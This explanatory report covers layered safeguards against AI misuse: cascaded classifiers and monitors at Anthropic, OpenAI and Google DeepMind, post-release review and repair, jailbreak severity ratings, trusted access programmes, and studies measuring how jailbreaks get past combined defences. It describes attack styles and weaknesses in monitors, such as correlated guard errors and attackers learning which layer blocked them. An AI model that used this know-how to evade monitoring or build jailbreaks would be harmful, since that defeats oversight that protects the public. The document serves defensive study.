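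The probe escalates about 5.5% of ordinary traffic and uses almost no computing power itself, so the system uses about 0.055*c*, roughly an eighth of the plain cascade's 0.43*c*. Anthropic says the classifiers would add about 1% to the computing power needed for Claude Opus 4's traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage for a chat model that needs less computing power.

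### How the four systems compare

Computing cost in the table is relative to Anthropic's own version of the 2025 design. A finding is a high-risk vulnerability.

| System | Computing cost | Findings per thousand queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Plain cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
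| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

The final system uses the least compute and has the lowest rate of findings, but it refuses about 140 more exchanges per million than the plain cascade. Anthropic measured the systems at different times, so changes in traffic may explain part of the difference. The final system's 0.050% refusal rate comes from December 2025, when it scored Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system's decisions don't affect users.

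In its announcement, Anthropic says refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%. That compares 0.050% with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the fall is 32%. The 0.050% and 0.073% figures also include any harmful queries that the classifiers rightly refused.

There are too few findings to rank the systems firmly. If the final system were no stronger than the oldest one and every query had the same chance of success, it would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger. The three systems that use them had eight findings in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the bounty's questions and rewards changed between campaigns.

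Anthropic also says that no one has found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But elsewhere in their paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions, and the single high-risk vulnerability meets that definition.

The plain cascade passed the same test in the bounty, but experts outside the bounty still found universal jailbreaks for it, which is another reason for caution. The paper thanks the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, for red teaming various versions of the system, but doesn't report what they found in the final one.

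Anthropic tested its own product, chose the questions and graded the answers. Later work by Cunningham and colleagues appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Peer reviewers can catch errors in a paper's methods, but they don't rerun a bounty.

### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT Agent describes a fast first-stage classifier that checks only whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model compares the text with OpenAI's list of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it. The system runs on all ChatGPT Agent traffic and checks the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

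The reasoning model reviews a question about why flu vaccines change every year, but not one about mortgage rates. It should classify the vaccine question as general science and let the answer through. The list has separate categories for detailed laboratory help that could be used for either medicine or a weapon, and for help that has almost no legitimate use.

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. The results below come from a different test for each stage.

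| Stage | Test material | Share of target content caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | A sample resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed | 83.8% | 64.7% |

A wrong flag from the topic classifier only wastes some computing power, but one from the monitor can block a legitimate answer. OpenAI accepted this in order to catch more dangerous answers. The share of harmful content that the cascade catches could be quite different from 80%, the product of 96.0% and 83.8%, because the first figure covers all biology, including harmless questions, and the second comes from deliberately difficult cases.

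OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5's reasoning models used the same two classifiers a month later. OpenAI did not repeat the tests, even though a different chat model may word its answers differently.

OpenAI had 19 testers with doctorates in biological fields attack GPT-5, and they reported 46 possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours. OpenAI considered three of them practically useful for developing a weapon and says its monitor would have blocked all three. In a separate campaign on a platform run by the red-teaming company Gray Swan, 277 of 28,367 attempts succeeded, or about 1%. OpenAI examined 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

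Finding afterwards that a classifier would have blocked an attack is weaker evidence than blocking it at the time, because the tester had no chance to respond to the block by trying something else. The UK's AI Security Institute had more opportunity to adapt, since OpenAI gave it the content policy and the monitor's written reasoning. The institute found several jailbreaks that got past GPT-5's own refusals but not the monitor, and one that got past every layer. OpenAI said it was fixing that one, and that anyone developing it would have triggered many flags and eventually lost their account.

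A reasoning model also takes time to reach a decision. OpenAI says it sometimes runs Safety Reasoner, its internal policy classifier, alongside the chat model so that the user doesn't have to wait, and intervenes if the classifier finds unsafe content. For GPT-5, OpenAI may withhold answers from users it has already flagged until the monitor has finished. With ChatGPT Agent, a user might briefly see forbidden information in the agent's visible work before the system blocks the final answer. OpenAI thinks such fragments are unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

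### From biology to cybersecurity

In February 2026, OpenAI applied the two-stage design to cybersecurity in GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The first stage looks for cybersecurity content, and a reasoning-based classifier then assesses prompts, tool calls and outputs. OpenAI wants to identify high-risk users as well as dangerous answers. A serious cyberattack takes many steps, and a scan of a network may look ordinary until the same account starts stealing passwords.

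*Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, says that OpenAI's monitors can send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. A security engineer flagged by mistake would then get a less capable assistant rather than a refusal.

OpenAI also lists a conversation monitor among the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026. With GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI added a monitor for harmful behaviour by the model itself. This monitor covers all use of the model with tools outside the company, and OpenAI says it takes a significant amount of computing power.

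### Three ways to choose what the second stage sees

The table sets these designs beside the cascade from DeepMind's study.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stage one looks for | Signs of a request for help with a cyberattack | Signs of harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Whether the text is about biology or, in later products, cybersecurity |
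| What goes to stage two | Prompts with scores between two thresholds | Exchanges with scores above one threshold, about 5.5% of traffic | Everything on the topic |
| What stage two does | Gemini decides | A classifier's score joins the probe's | A reasoning model decides |
| What the system judges | Prompts | Prompts and answers together, during writing | Prompts, tool calls and answers |
| What the developer has published | Probe designs, error rates on nine test sets and estimated costs, but few details of the deployed system | Training method, relative costs, refusal rates and bounty results | An outline, accuracy figures for the biology system and summaries of red teaming, but no escalation rate in the 2025 cards |

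The table can't show which design is safest because each company reports a different measure. DeepMind reports a weighted error on prompts about cyberattacks, Anthropic counts vulnerabilities per thousand queries, and OpenAI reports the share of biological content each stage catches. No one has published a test of all three designs on the same attacks and the same ordinary traffic.

The designs have different weaknesses. A topic classifier escalates a dangerous question even if it sounds innocent, as long as it is recognisably about biology. But it also sends every biology student's question to the reasoning model. If 2% of a service's traffic were about biology, a classifier with OpenAI's accuracy figures would escalate about 2.6% of all traffic. On a service for biologists, it would escalate nearly everything and save almost no computation.

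A probe that looks for harm doesn't have to escalate most of those students' exchanges. But it has to do part of the difficult classification itself, and, as in DeepMind's cascade, attacks that the probe misses never reach the second stage. Anthropic reduces this risk by escalating far more traffic than it expects to block. With 5.5% escalated and 0.05% refused, the second stage clears about 109 of every 110 exchanges it receives.

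DeepMind's cascade is the only one of the three in which the first stage can block a request by itself. Very few prompts score high enough to be blocked this way, so sending them to Gemini as well would take little extra compute, and it would give users with alarming but legitimate questions a second check. But Gemini could let through attacks that the probe had correctly flagged. Anthropic's weighted sum is a compromise in which the classifier can overrule the probe, but only if its score is strong enough to outweigh the probe's.

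## Monitoring and repair after release

In a cascade like Anthropic's, a new jailbreak that the probe scores low can keep working without being flagged. The developer has to find such failures in other ways, then choose between quick repairs that stop one person and slow ones that protect everyone.

### Finding failures in public use

Reviewers usually start with conversations that the classifiers have flagged. People or a strong language model read them, set aside the false alarms and look for unfamiliar techniques. Flags can also help reviewers find attacks that the classifiers missed. Someone developing a jailbreak tends to fail many times first, so reviewers should look at an account that has 30 blocked requests in an afternoon and then gets a long answer on the same subject.

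Developers can also check conversations after they end. Nobody is waiting for the result, so they can use a larger, slower model than they could during the conversation. Anthropic lists this offline monitoring among the safeguards for its model Claude Fable 5.

Random samples rarely contain attacks. If a service has ten harmful exchanges in a million and its classifier misses one, a random sample of 10,000 exchanges has a 1% chance of including the missed one. Reviewers will find more attacks if they sample exchanges that scored just below the classifier's threshold, or exchanges from accounts with several earlier flags.

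Most user reports are likely to come from people whom the model wrongly refused, misled or upset, because a person who wanted forbidden help and got it has no reason to complain. Outsiders may notice misuse, for example when a security company studies a piece of malicious software. Neilon (2024), in *From Crisis to Control*, describes a response plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. Under this plan, the developer decides in advance who will respond and which events will trigger a response, such as unusual patterns of use or outside reports of misuse.

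Bounties and reporting programmes bring in attacks from people who might otherwise keep them secret or publish them. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, receives hundreds of submissions a month. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites researchers who combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A developer that receives so many reports needs a way to decide which to fix first.

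### The order of repairs

If reviewers discover that a user has got a model to write working password-stealing software, the developer first blocks the account, which takes minutes. Reviewers save the conversation and search other accounts for the same technique, because the user may have more than one account or may have shared the method.

Next, the developer adjusts the classifier by lowering its threshold or adding a temporary rule that catches the known wording. This protects against other users who try the same attack, but it blocks more legitimate requests. The developer then generates variants of the attack, retrains the classifier on them, and checks it on harmless traffic. If the new version works, the developer can raise the threshold again.

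The developer retrains the chat model last, adding the confirmed attacks to the training data for a later version. That version needs a full round of safety and capability tests before release.

A severe failure may require withdrawing the model. This stops the attack completely, but legitimate users all lose access too. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* mentions a 2026 incident that made Fable 5 temporarily unavailable.

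IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) summarises Anthropic's published study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 had used it to move deeper into a network they had already broken into. Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the study included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, and a change in what Anthropic detected could also have raised the share.

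The study also shows why reviewers need to read what an account did. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is a poor indicator of skill. Whether someone used a chat window or a programming tool didn't predict risk, but the stage of the attack at which they used AI was more informative.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* concerns attacks that extract a model's hidden chain of thought, which someone could use to train a copy without safeguards. The repair changed both the model and the safeguards around it. In OpenAI's automated tests, the average attack success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. These figures don't show how much each change contributed.

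### Learning from one example

Retraining a classifier quickly is useful only if it can learn from the few attacks that reviewers have found. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on six known jailbreak strategies, including coded requests and conversations that escalate gradually. For each strategy, they prepared attacks for training and similar attacks for testing. They also prepared a modified version, left out of training, like one an attacker might try after being blocked.

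Peng and colleagues protected three chat models, including GPT-4o, with Llama Guard 2, an older Meta classifier that they applied only to the prompts. They then gave the defence a small number of successful attacks. In a step they call jailbreak proliferation, another language model summarised the strategy behind each attack and wrote similar attacks for other forbidden requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.

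They compared five ways of using the new attacks:

- retraining the guardrail classifier on them;
- having a language model write text patterns that match them;
- training a simple embedding classifier on them;
- showing the guardrail classifier the five most similar attacks whenever it judges a prompt;
- adding text to the user's prompt that neutralises the attack.

Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on similar attacks and 93.6% on modified ones. If 500 of every 1,000 attacks had succeeded before, about 2 in 1,000 similar attacks and 32 in 1,000 modified ones would succeed afterwards. Text patterns reduced the success of similar attacks more than 15-fold but were much less effective against modified ones.

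Peng and colleagues set the retrained classifier's threshold to keep its original refusal rate, and refusals of ordinary WildChat prompts rose only slightly. But they acknowledge that including other WildChat prompts in the training data probably helped. A developer would need to repeat the check on its own traffic.

The experiment also begins after someone has noticed a successful attack. The team assumes that a later check can recognise harmful answers, but doesn't measure how long detection takes. The delay matters less if an attacker needs many answers, as Anthropic assumes for weapons, and more if one answer is enough. The modified attacks were set in advance, so nobody studied the retrained classifier to find a way around it.

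*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a similar process in a working product, whose small classifier went through six rounds of updates. Each round began with a confirmed threat, which could be a new jailbreak technique or a kind of harm the classifier didn't yet cover. The paper also criticises the usual test sets for staying largely fixed while new threats appear. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) likewise argues for continual updates, after testing a version of Llama Guard on 100 unsafe requests disguised in three ways.

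### Rating a jailbreak

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers only cyber misuse. Business Standard reports that the framework is meant to help organisations decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework until then.

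The framework scores four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The table applies the framework to a hypothetical jailbreak, a long conversation that gets a model to find exploitable flaws in online-shop software. In this example, a tester with special access found the jailbreak after weeks of automated searching, and someone later posted it on a public forum.

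| Component | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Score when found | Score once public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Similar to a model without safeguards | 2 | 2 |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack | 1 | 1 |
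| Ease of discovery | Needs special access, great expense or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | 4 | 7 |

The jailbreak gets 2 for capability gain because the jailbroken model finds flaws that public scanners miss, though a model without safeguards would find more. Its scope is 1 because it works on several shop programs but doesn't help with other kinds of attack. Ease of deployment is also 1 because the user has to correct the model several times, which takes some knowledge of security. Another reviewer could reasonably choose different middle scores.

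Publication raises the likelihood score from 1 to 4 without making the attack more powerful. The total score determines a label from low to critical, but the capability gain limits how low or high that label can be. If a free scanner later finds the same flaws, the capability gain falls to 0 and the jailbreak no longer ranks as serious, however easy it is to use. The developer would then handle it under its ordinary policies.

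Anthropic proposed a similar scale in July 2026, with five levels and larger steps in severity towards the top. Its four scores produce a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for example if no quick repair exists. Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero because every scanner detects it.

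### Trusted access for cyber defenders

A hospital's security team may ask for help breaking into the hospital's network as part of an authorised test, and a criminal gang can make the same request. Anthropic puts such tests, along with writing programs that exploit software flaws, in a category it calls high-risk dual use. Whether a request in this category is legitimate depends on who is asking and whether they have permission, which a classifier can't reliably determine from the text. For Fable 5, Anthropic planned to block these requests until it had better ways to restrict access to only known good users.

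It also blocks many safer requests as a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Narrowing the margin for everyone would help attackers as well as defenders. Trusted access avoids this problem by giving vetted users a model with fewer filters.

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, says it has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Partners get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which finds and fixes software flaws with Google's security agent, CodeMender. Flynn, who oversees security and privacy at Google, argues that early access gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers can exploit the same capabilities. Defenders gain that time only if attackers don't already have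 a comparable model.

According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may simulate authorised attacks, analyse malware and take software apart to see how it works, for defence or academic research. They must limit access to their own security teams, use strong login protection and track employees' use, and they can't share or sell access. These controls matter because someone who steals a partner's login would get the less restricted model.

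OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and, according to its *Security* news page, announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders the same day. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI said when announcing the model that it planned to use the Daybreak programme to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards.

Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon discusses Fairwind as part of trusted access, in a section of about two pages. Its section on post-launch monitoring and account enforcement is less than a page long, which leaves little room for evidence about how accurately Google identifies abusive accounts.

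### OpenAI's layers at each stage

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes four layers of protection: model alignment, sandboxing (isolating a model from outside systems), safeguards that block actions or content, and monitoring. How much OpenAI relies on each layer depends on who is using the model and what the model can access.

During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, says that models in training have no access to the live internet. On 20 September, a configuration error gave one model limited access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. It acts on the computers that run the model, so research teams don't each have to build their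 own off switch.

When OpenAI's staff start using a model, they may connect it to the internet, internal messages and code. Sandboxing then offers less protection, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring. The monitors check for attempts to get around security limits or send data to unauthorised places.

For public release, OpenAI says it aims to protect against misuse and misalignment "at scale". EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company monitors most external uses of its models and all internal uses that involve tools.

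### Privacy, wrongful bans and published weights

Broad monitoring means that software examines conversations that users may consider private. Because most flags are false alarms, most of the conversations that human reviewers open will belong to innocent users, though the usual defence is that reviewers read only a small share of the total. A developer can reduce the intrusion by hiding names, deleting old conversations and having a stronger model check flags before people do. However, reviewers who discover a new jailbreak can't search deleted conversations for earlier uses of it.

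Security researchers face a greater risk of wrongful bans because their work resembles an attack. They may send hundreds of forbidden requests to find one weakness, which they intend to report. If they are banned, the developer may lose that report. Trusted access helps people at approved organisations, but an independent researcher may not qualify for a programme like Fairwind. Developers can reduce the harm by offering appeals. Before closing an account, they can also send suspicious requests to a weaker model, as OpenAI does for some cyber traffic.

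None of these measures work once a developer publishes a model's weights and someone runs it on their own computer. The developer can't see the conversations, close the account or update the copy. Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that users can probably remove the guardrails from any such model, which could make a dangerous release impossible to reverse. It recommends testing how well models resist this removal before release and placing obligations on companies that host models for others. Those companies could monitor their customers, but not people who use their own hardware.

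Published weights also let legitimate users study the model and keep their conversations private. Flynn notes that defenders can use smaller open-weight models, though these may struggle with complex repairs and require teams to build their own tools. Attackers who lose an account can switch to such models too, so a ban is most effective when the blocked model is much more capable than the ones they can download.

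## How well the combined defences hold up

A developer that hosts its own model can keep refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring in place. Each layer misses some attacks, and the developer counts on another layer to catch them. How well this works depends on how often two layers miss the same attack.

### Two layers and the overlap in their errors

Suppose a chat model's refusals stop 90% of attacks and a classifier, used alone, also stops 90%. If their errors are independent, the classifier catches nine-tenths of the attacks that get past the model, and 1% succeed. If the classifier misses exactly the attacks that the model misses, it adds nothing and 10% succeed. In general, the share of attacks that get past both is

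$$m_{12} = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they coincide. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks succeed in this example.

The layers' failures probably overlap to some extent, because a developer often trains the chat model and the classifier on the same red-team findings, so an attack that no tester thought of is new to both. The overlap should be smaller when the layers use different information. For example, account monitoring can count a user's blocked requests over several weeks, and disguising a single message doesn't change that count. Anthropic's probe and classifier, which use different information, made less similar errors than two classifiers that read the same text.

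Feedback to the attacker can weaken even independent layers. If each new wording has a 10% chance of getting past each of two layers, an attacker who has to beat both at once needs 100 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt, and can keep whatever beat the first layer while working on the second, needs only about 20. Real attacks can seldom be split into separate steps like this, but the example gives a reason to tell hired testers which layer blocked them and to hide that from users.

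### CASCADE: 15 defences, alone and combined

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks and 15 defences at three stages. Input guards classify the prompt, input modifications add to or change its text, and output guards classify the prompt and answer together. In the main tests, the defences protected two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Attacks often succeed against these models, which makes it easier to see what a defence contributes.

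Luo and Han first ran the attacks on unguarded models and kept five effective ones. Two use text computed on another model, one restricts the style of the answer, one disguises the request as a different task, and one has a language model rewrite the request. The attacker had 5 to 80 queries for each of 100 forbidden goals, depending on the attack, and a goal counted as achieved if any query succeeded. The table shows how much each setup reduced the attack success rate per goal, averaged over the five attacks and both models. Luo and Han measured the change in answer quality on three newer models, using a test in which a language model compares answers to ordinary requests.

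| Defence | Reduction in attack success rate | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to behave responsibly, added to the prompt | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| WildGuard on answers | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| WildGuard on prompts | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on answers | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Two guards on prompts, then two on answers | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| Two guards on prompts, a reminder, then three guards on answers | 97.4% | −9.2% |

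Combining guards clearly helped, and a good combination need not reduce answer quality more than a single guard does. The strongest setup in the table added about 2.2 seconds to each answer, compared with about half a second for the four guards without the reminder.

In these results, the guards' errors were also correlated. On Vicuna, one of the attacks that use computed text succeeded on 79% of goals in a single run of five versions. When checking answers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each missed about 10% of these successes. With independent errors, about 1% would have got past both guards, but 5.5% did, a correlation of about 0.5.

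The overlap was greater for the attack on answer style. Of 500 attempts on GPT-3.5, ten got past Llama Guard, 16 got past WildGuard and nine got past both. If the errors had been independent, fewer than one attempt would have got past both. Some of this overlap may come from the grader, a language model that agreed with human labels 90% of the time in a sample of defended tests. If it labelled a harmless answer as harmful, both guards would be counted as wrong for correctly letting the answer through.

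Results for Vicuna are mixed on whether guards at different stages overlap less. They might, because one guard checks only the prompt and the other also checks the answer. The results are success rates per goal with repeated attempts.

| Attack | No guards | Two input guards | Two output guards | All four | All four, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text computed on another model | 93% | 16% | 7% | 0% | 1% |
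| Request disguised as another task | 100% | 19% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| Request rewritten by a language model | 91% | 48% | 11% | 4% | 6% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because an attack has to get past all four guards on the same attempt. Still, the assumption of independence fits the first and third attacks reasonably well. It fits the second poorly, where the output guards added nothing. A developer who tested only the first attack would badly overestimate the benefit of the extra guards.

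Small differences in the study's attack success rates mean little. Extra guards can only block more requests, yet adding output guards seemed to raise the success rate for disguised requests from 19% to 20%. In another case, adding them to the input guards seemed to raise it from 0% to 3%.

### One attempt or many

A guard that looks strong against single attempts can fail against repeated ones. With Llama Guard 3 checking Vicuna's answers, the other attack that uses computed text succeeded in 1.5% of single attempts, but on 6% of goals when it had 15 attempts at each. If the attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded on about 20% of goals, so the successes must have been concentrated on a few goals.

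Repetition made a much greater difference for requests disguised as another task. A single run of three versions succeeded on 35% of goals, and 12 runs succeeded on 97%. Attacks succeeded less often against WildGuard, but their success rate still rose from 15.5% to 65%. A developer therefore can't calculate the effect of repeated attempts from a single-attempt rate and has to measure it by running the attacks repeatedly. It can also limit attempts by suspending accounts with many blocked requests.

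### Newer models and attacks aimed at the defence

Luo and Han repeated part of the study on two small but more recent models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with reasoning switched off and 200 mostly new goals. Without extra defences, the five attacks succeeded on between 2% and 74% of goals on GPT-5.4 mini and between 28.5% and 99.5% on Flash-Lite. The strongest setup in the first table stopped every attack on GPT-5.4 mini. On Flash-Lite it stopped four of the five, but the fifth, disguised requests, still succeeded on 16.5% of goals.

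This setup increased over-refusal, rejecting about 8% of XSTest's harmless questions, while the unguarded models rejected none. A lighter pair of input guards rejected only 1.2%, but with those guards, requests rewritten by a language model succeeded on 21.5% of goals on GPT-5.4 mini and 57% on Flash-Lite.

Luo and Han left out the leading commercial models, partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in early trials. That is encouraging for those models, but it is better evidence about these attacks than about what a skilled attacker could do. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on unguarded models, so they may have missed attacks that target a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they tested.

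Even without an adaptive attacker, a defence can do very well against some attacks and fail against others. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) compared several defences on small models. One of them, which trains the model to give safe answers when it sees a hidden trigger, reduced the success rate of two attacks on Llama 3.1 to zero. A third attack succeeded on 96% of goals with this defence and 88% without it.

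The team's own method, which trains the model to write down the purpose of a request before answering, reduced the third attack's success rate to 19% on Llama 3.1 and 40% on GPT-4.1 mini. The team counted an attack as successful only if the answer got the highest harm score, so these rates exclude answers that were harmful but less complete.

### Expert hours at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks AI systems that companies have released or are about to release. It measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that works about as well as using a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes tests for biological misuse on two systems released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes of expert time, and jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times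 as long.

AISI credits the improvement in some systems to safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. But it has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and progress has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, gives an example in which jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Adding a classifier only for biology would produce a gap like this.

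More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them.

The most recent times are for cybersecurity.

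| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system in AISI's comparison, unnamed | Biological | 10 minutes, using a jailbreak that was already public |
| System released six months later, unnamed | Biological | More than 7 hours, with a new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks found |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder, which also reports that OpenAI updated its safeguards several times afterwards but that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to uncover similar ones.

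The times in the table don't form a trend, because the systems, the subjects and the testers' access differ. In 2025, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off individual defences so that testers could study the others. An outsider without this help would probably take longer to develop an attack. AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one in its second biological test.

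Measuring an attack's difficulty by expert time also leaves out the work that computers do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's team used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to an unnamed system, which eventually gave instructions for making a lethal substance. An attack that takes an expert six hours may therefore need many queries, which cost money and give the developer more chances to notice it.

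### What OpenAI's 2026 tests add

Developers can search for jailbreaks on a scale that AISI's human testers can't match. OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100 chip. AISI's results for the same model show that a search of this size can still miss attacks that experts find within hours.

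OpenAI then concentrated on strengthening the next model's own refusals. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeed also depends on how many of the remaining 8.5% the classifiers around Astra catch, which the refusal rate doesn't show. If they missed a tenth of those, fewer than 1% of all attacks would succeed, but if they missed the same attacks as the model, all 8.5% would.

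Astra's system card describes two kinds of jailbreak test, both run without the safeguards around the model. The first uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models were therefore likely to score lower, so the comparison exaggerates Astra's improvement. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes the test a better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

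The second test uses attackers that adapt over several turns, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help across a set number of attempts. This is closer to how a determined attacker works, and Astra did better than earlier models. Like OpenAI's earlier robustness results for GPT-5.6, the model-only tests measure one layer of the defences. Four outside firms tested the system with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which is better evidence about the complete system.

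### Closed and open-weight models

In November 2026, Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI published a comparison that shows how much protection varies between models. In September, Scale had sent six models 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, written by people to cover the capabilities and tactics on its list. A language model counted an answer as a violation if it was aimed at attack and specific enough to act on.

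The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts (roughly 810). Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%. Scale sells red teaming to frontier AI companies and other organisations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such testing matters. Its customers may also include developers of the models it compared.

Each prompt was a single message, so the test doesn't show how the closed models would respond to someone who kept trying. AISI's work on GPT-5.5 suggests that a model can have a low violation rate on single messages and still have a universal jailbreak that takes a few hours to find. The rates also don't measure over-refusal, since a model that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero.

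AISI notes that basic techniques can remove an open-weight model's trained refusals with few resources, so an attacker may not need a jailbreak. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better, because it leaves less harmful knowledge for an attacker to uncover. In October 2026, AISI reported that this approach was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that the protection might not survive further training by a user.

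Open-weight models limit what safeguards on closed ones can achieve. In a comparison of cyber capabilities, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. An attacker who can't jailbreak the best closed model can therefore wait a few months for an open one with similar cyber capabilities. Oathout and colleagues argue that refusing a developer's basic security question protects nobody if an attacker can get the answer from a more permissive model. Their argument is convincing for basic questions, but less so for tasks that only the newest closed models can do.

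### Whether slowing attackers down is enough

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so the practical dispute is over how hard jailbreaking needs to be. One view is that safeguards are adequate if they make severe misuse slow and expensive. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but attackers can't yet use it cheaply. Governments and companies can use this time to repair software, strengthen regulation or prepare for an attack. Safeguards may only be able to delay misuse, because the cost of building a model with a given capability falls quickly.

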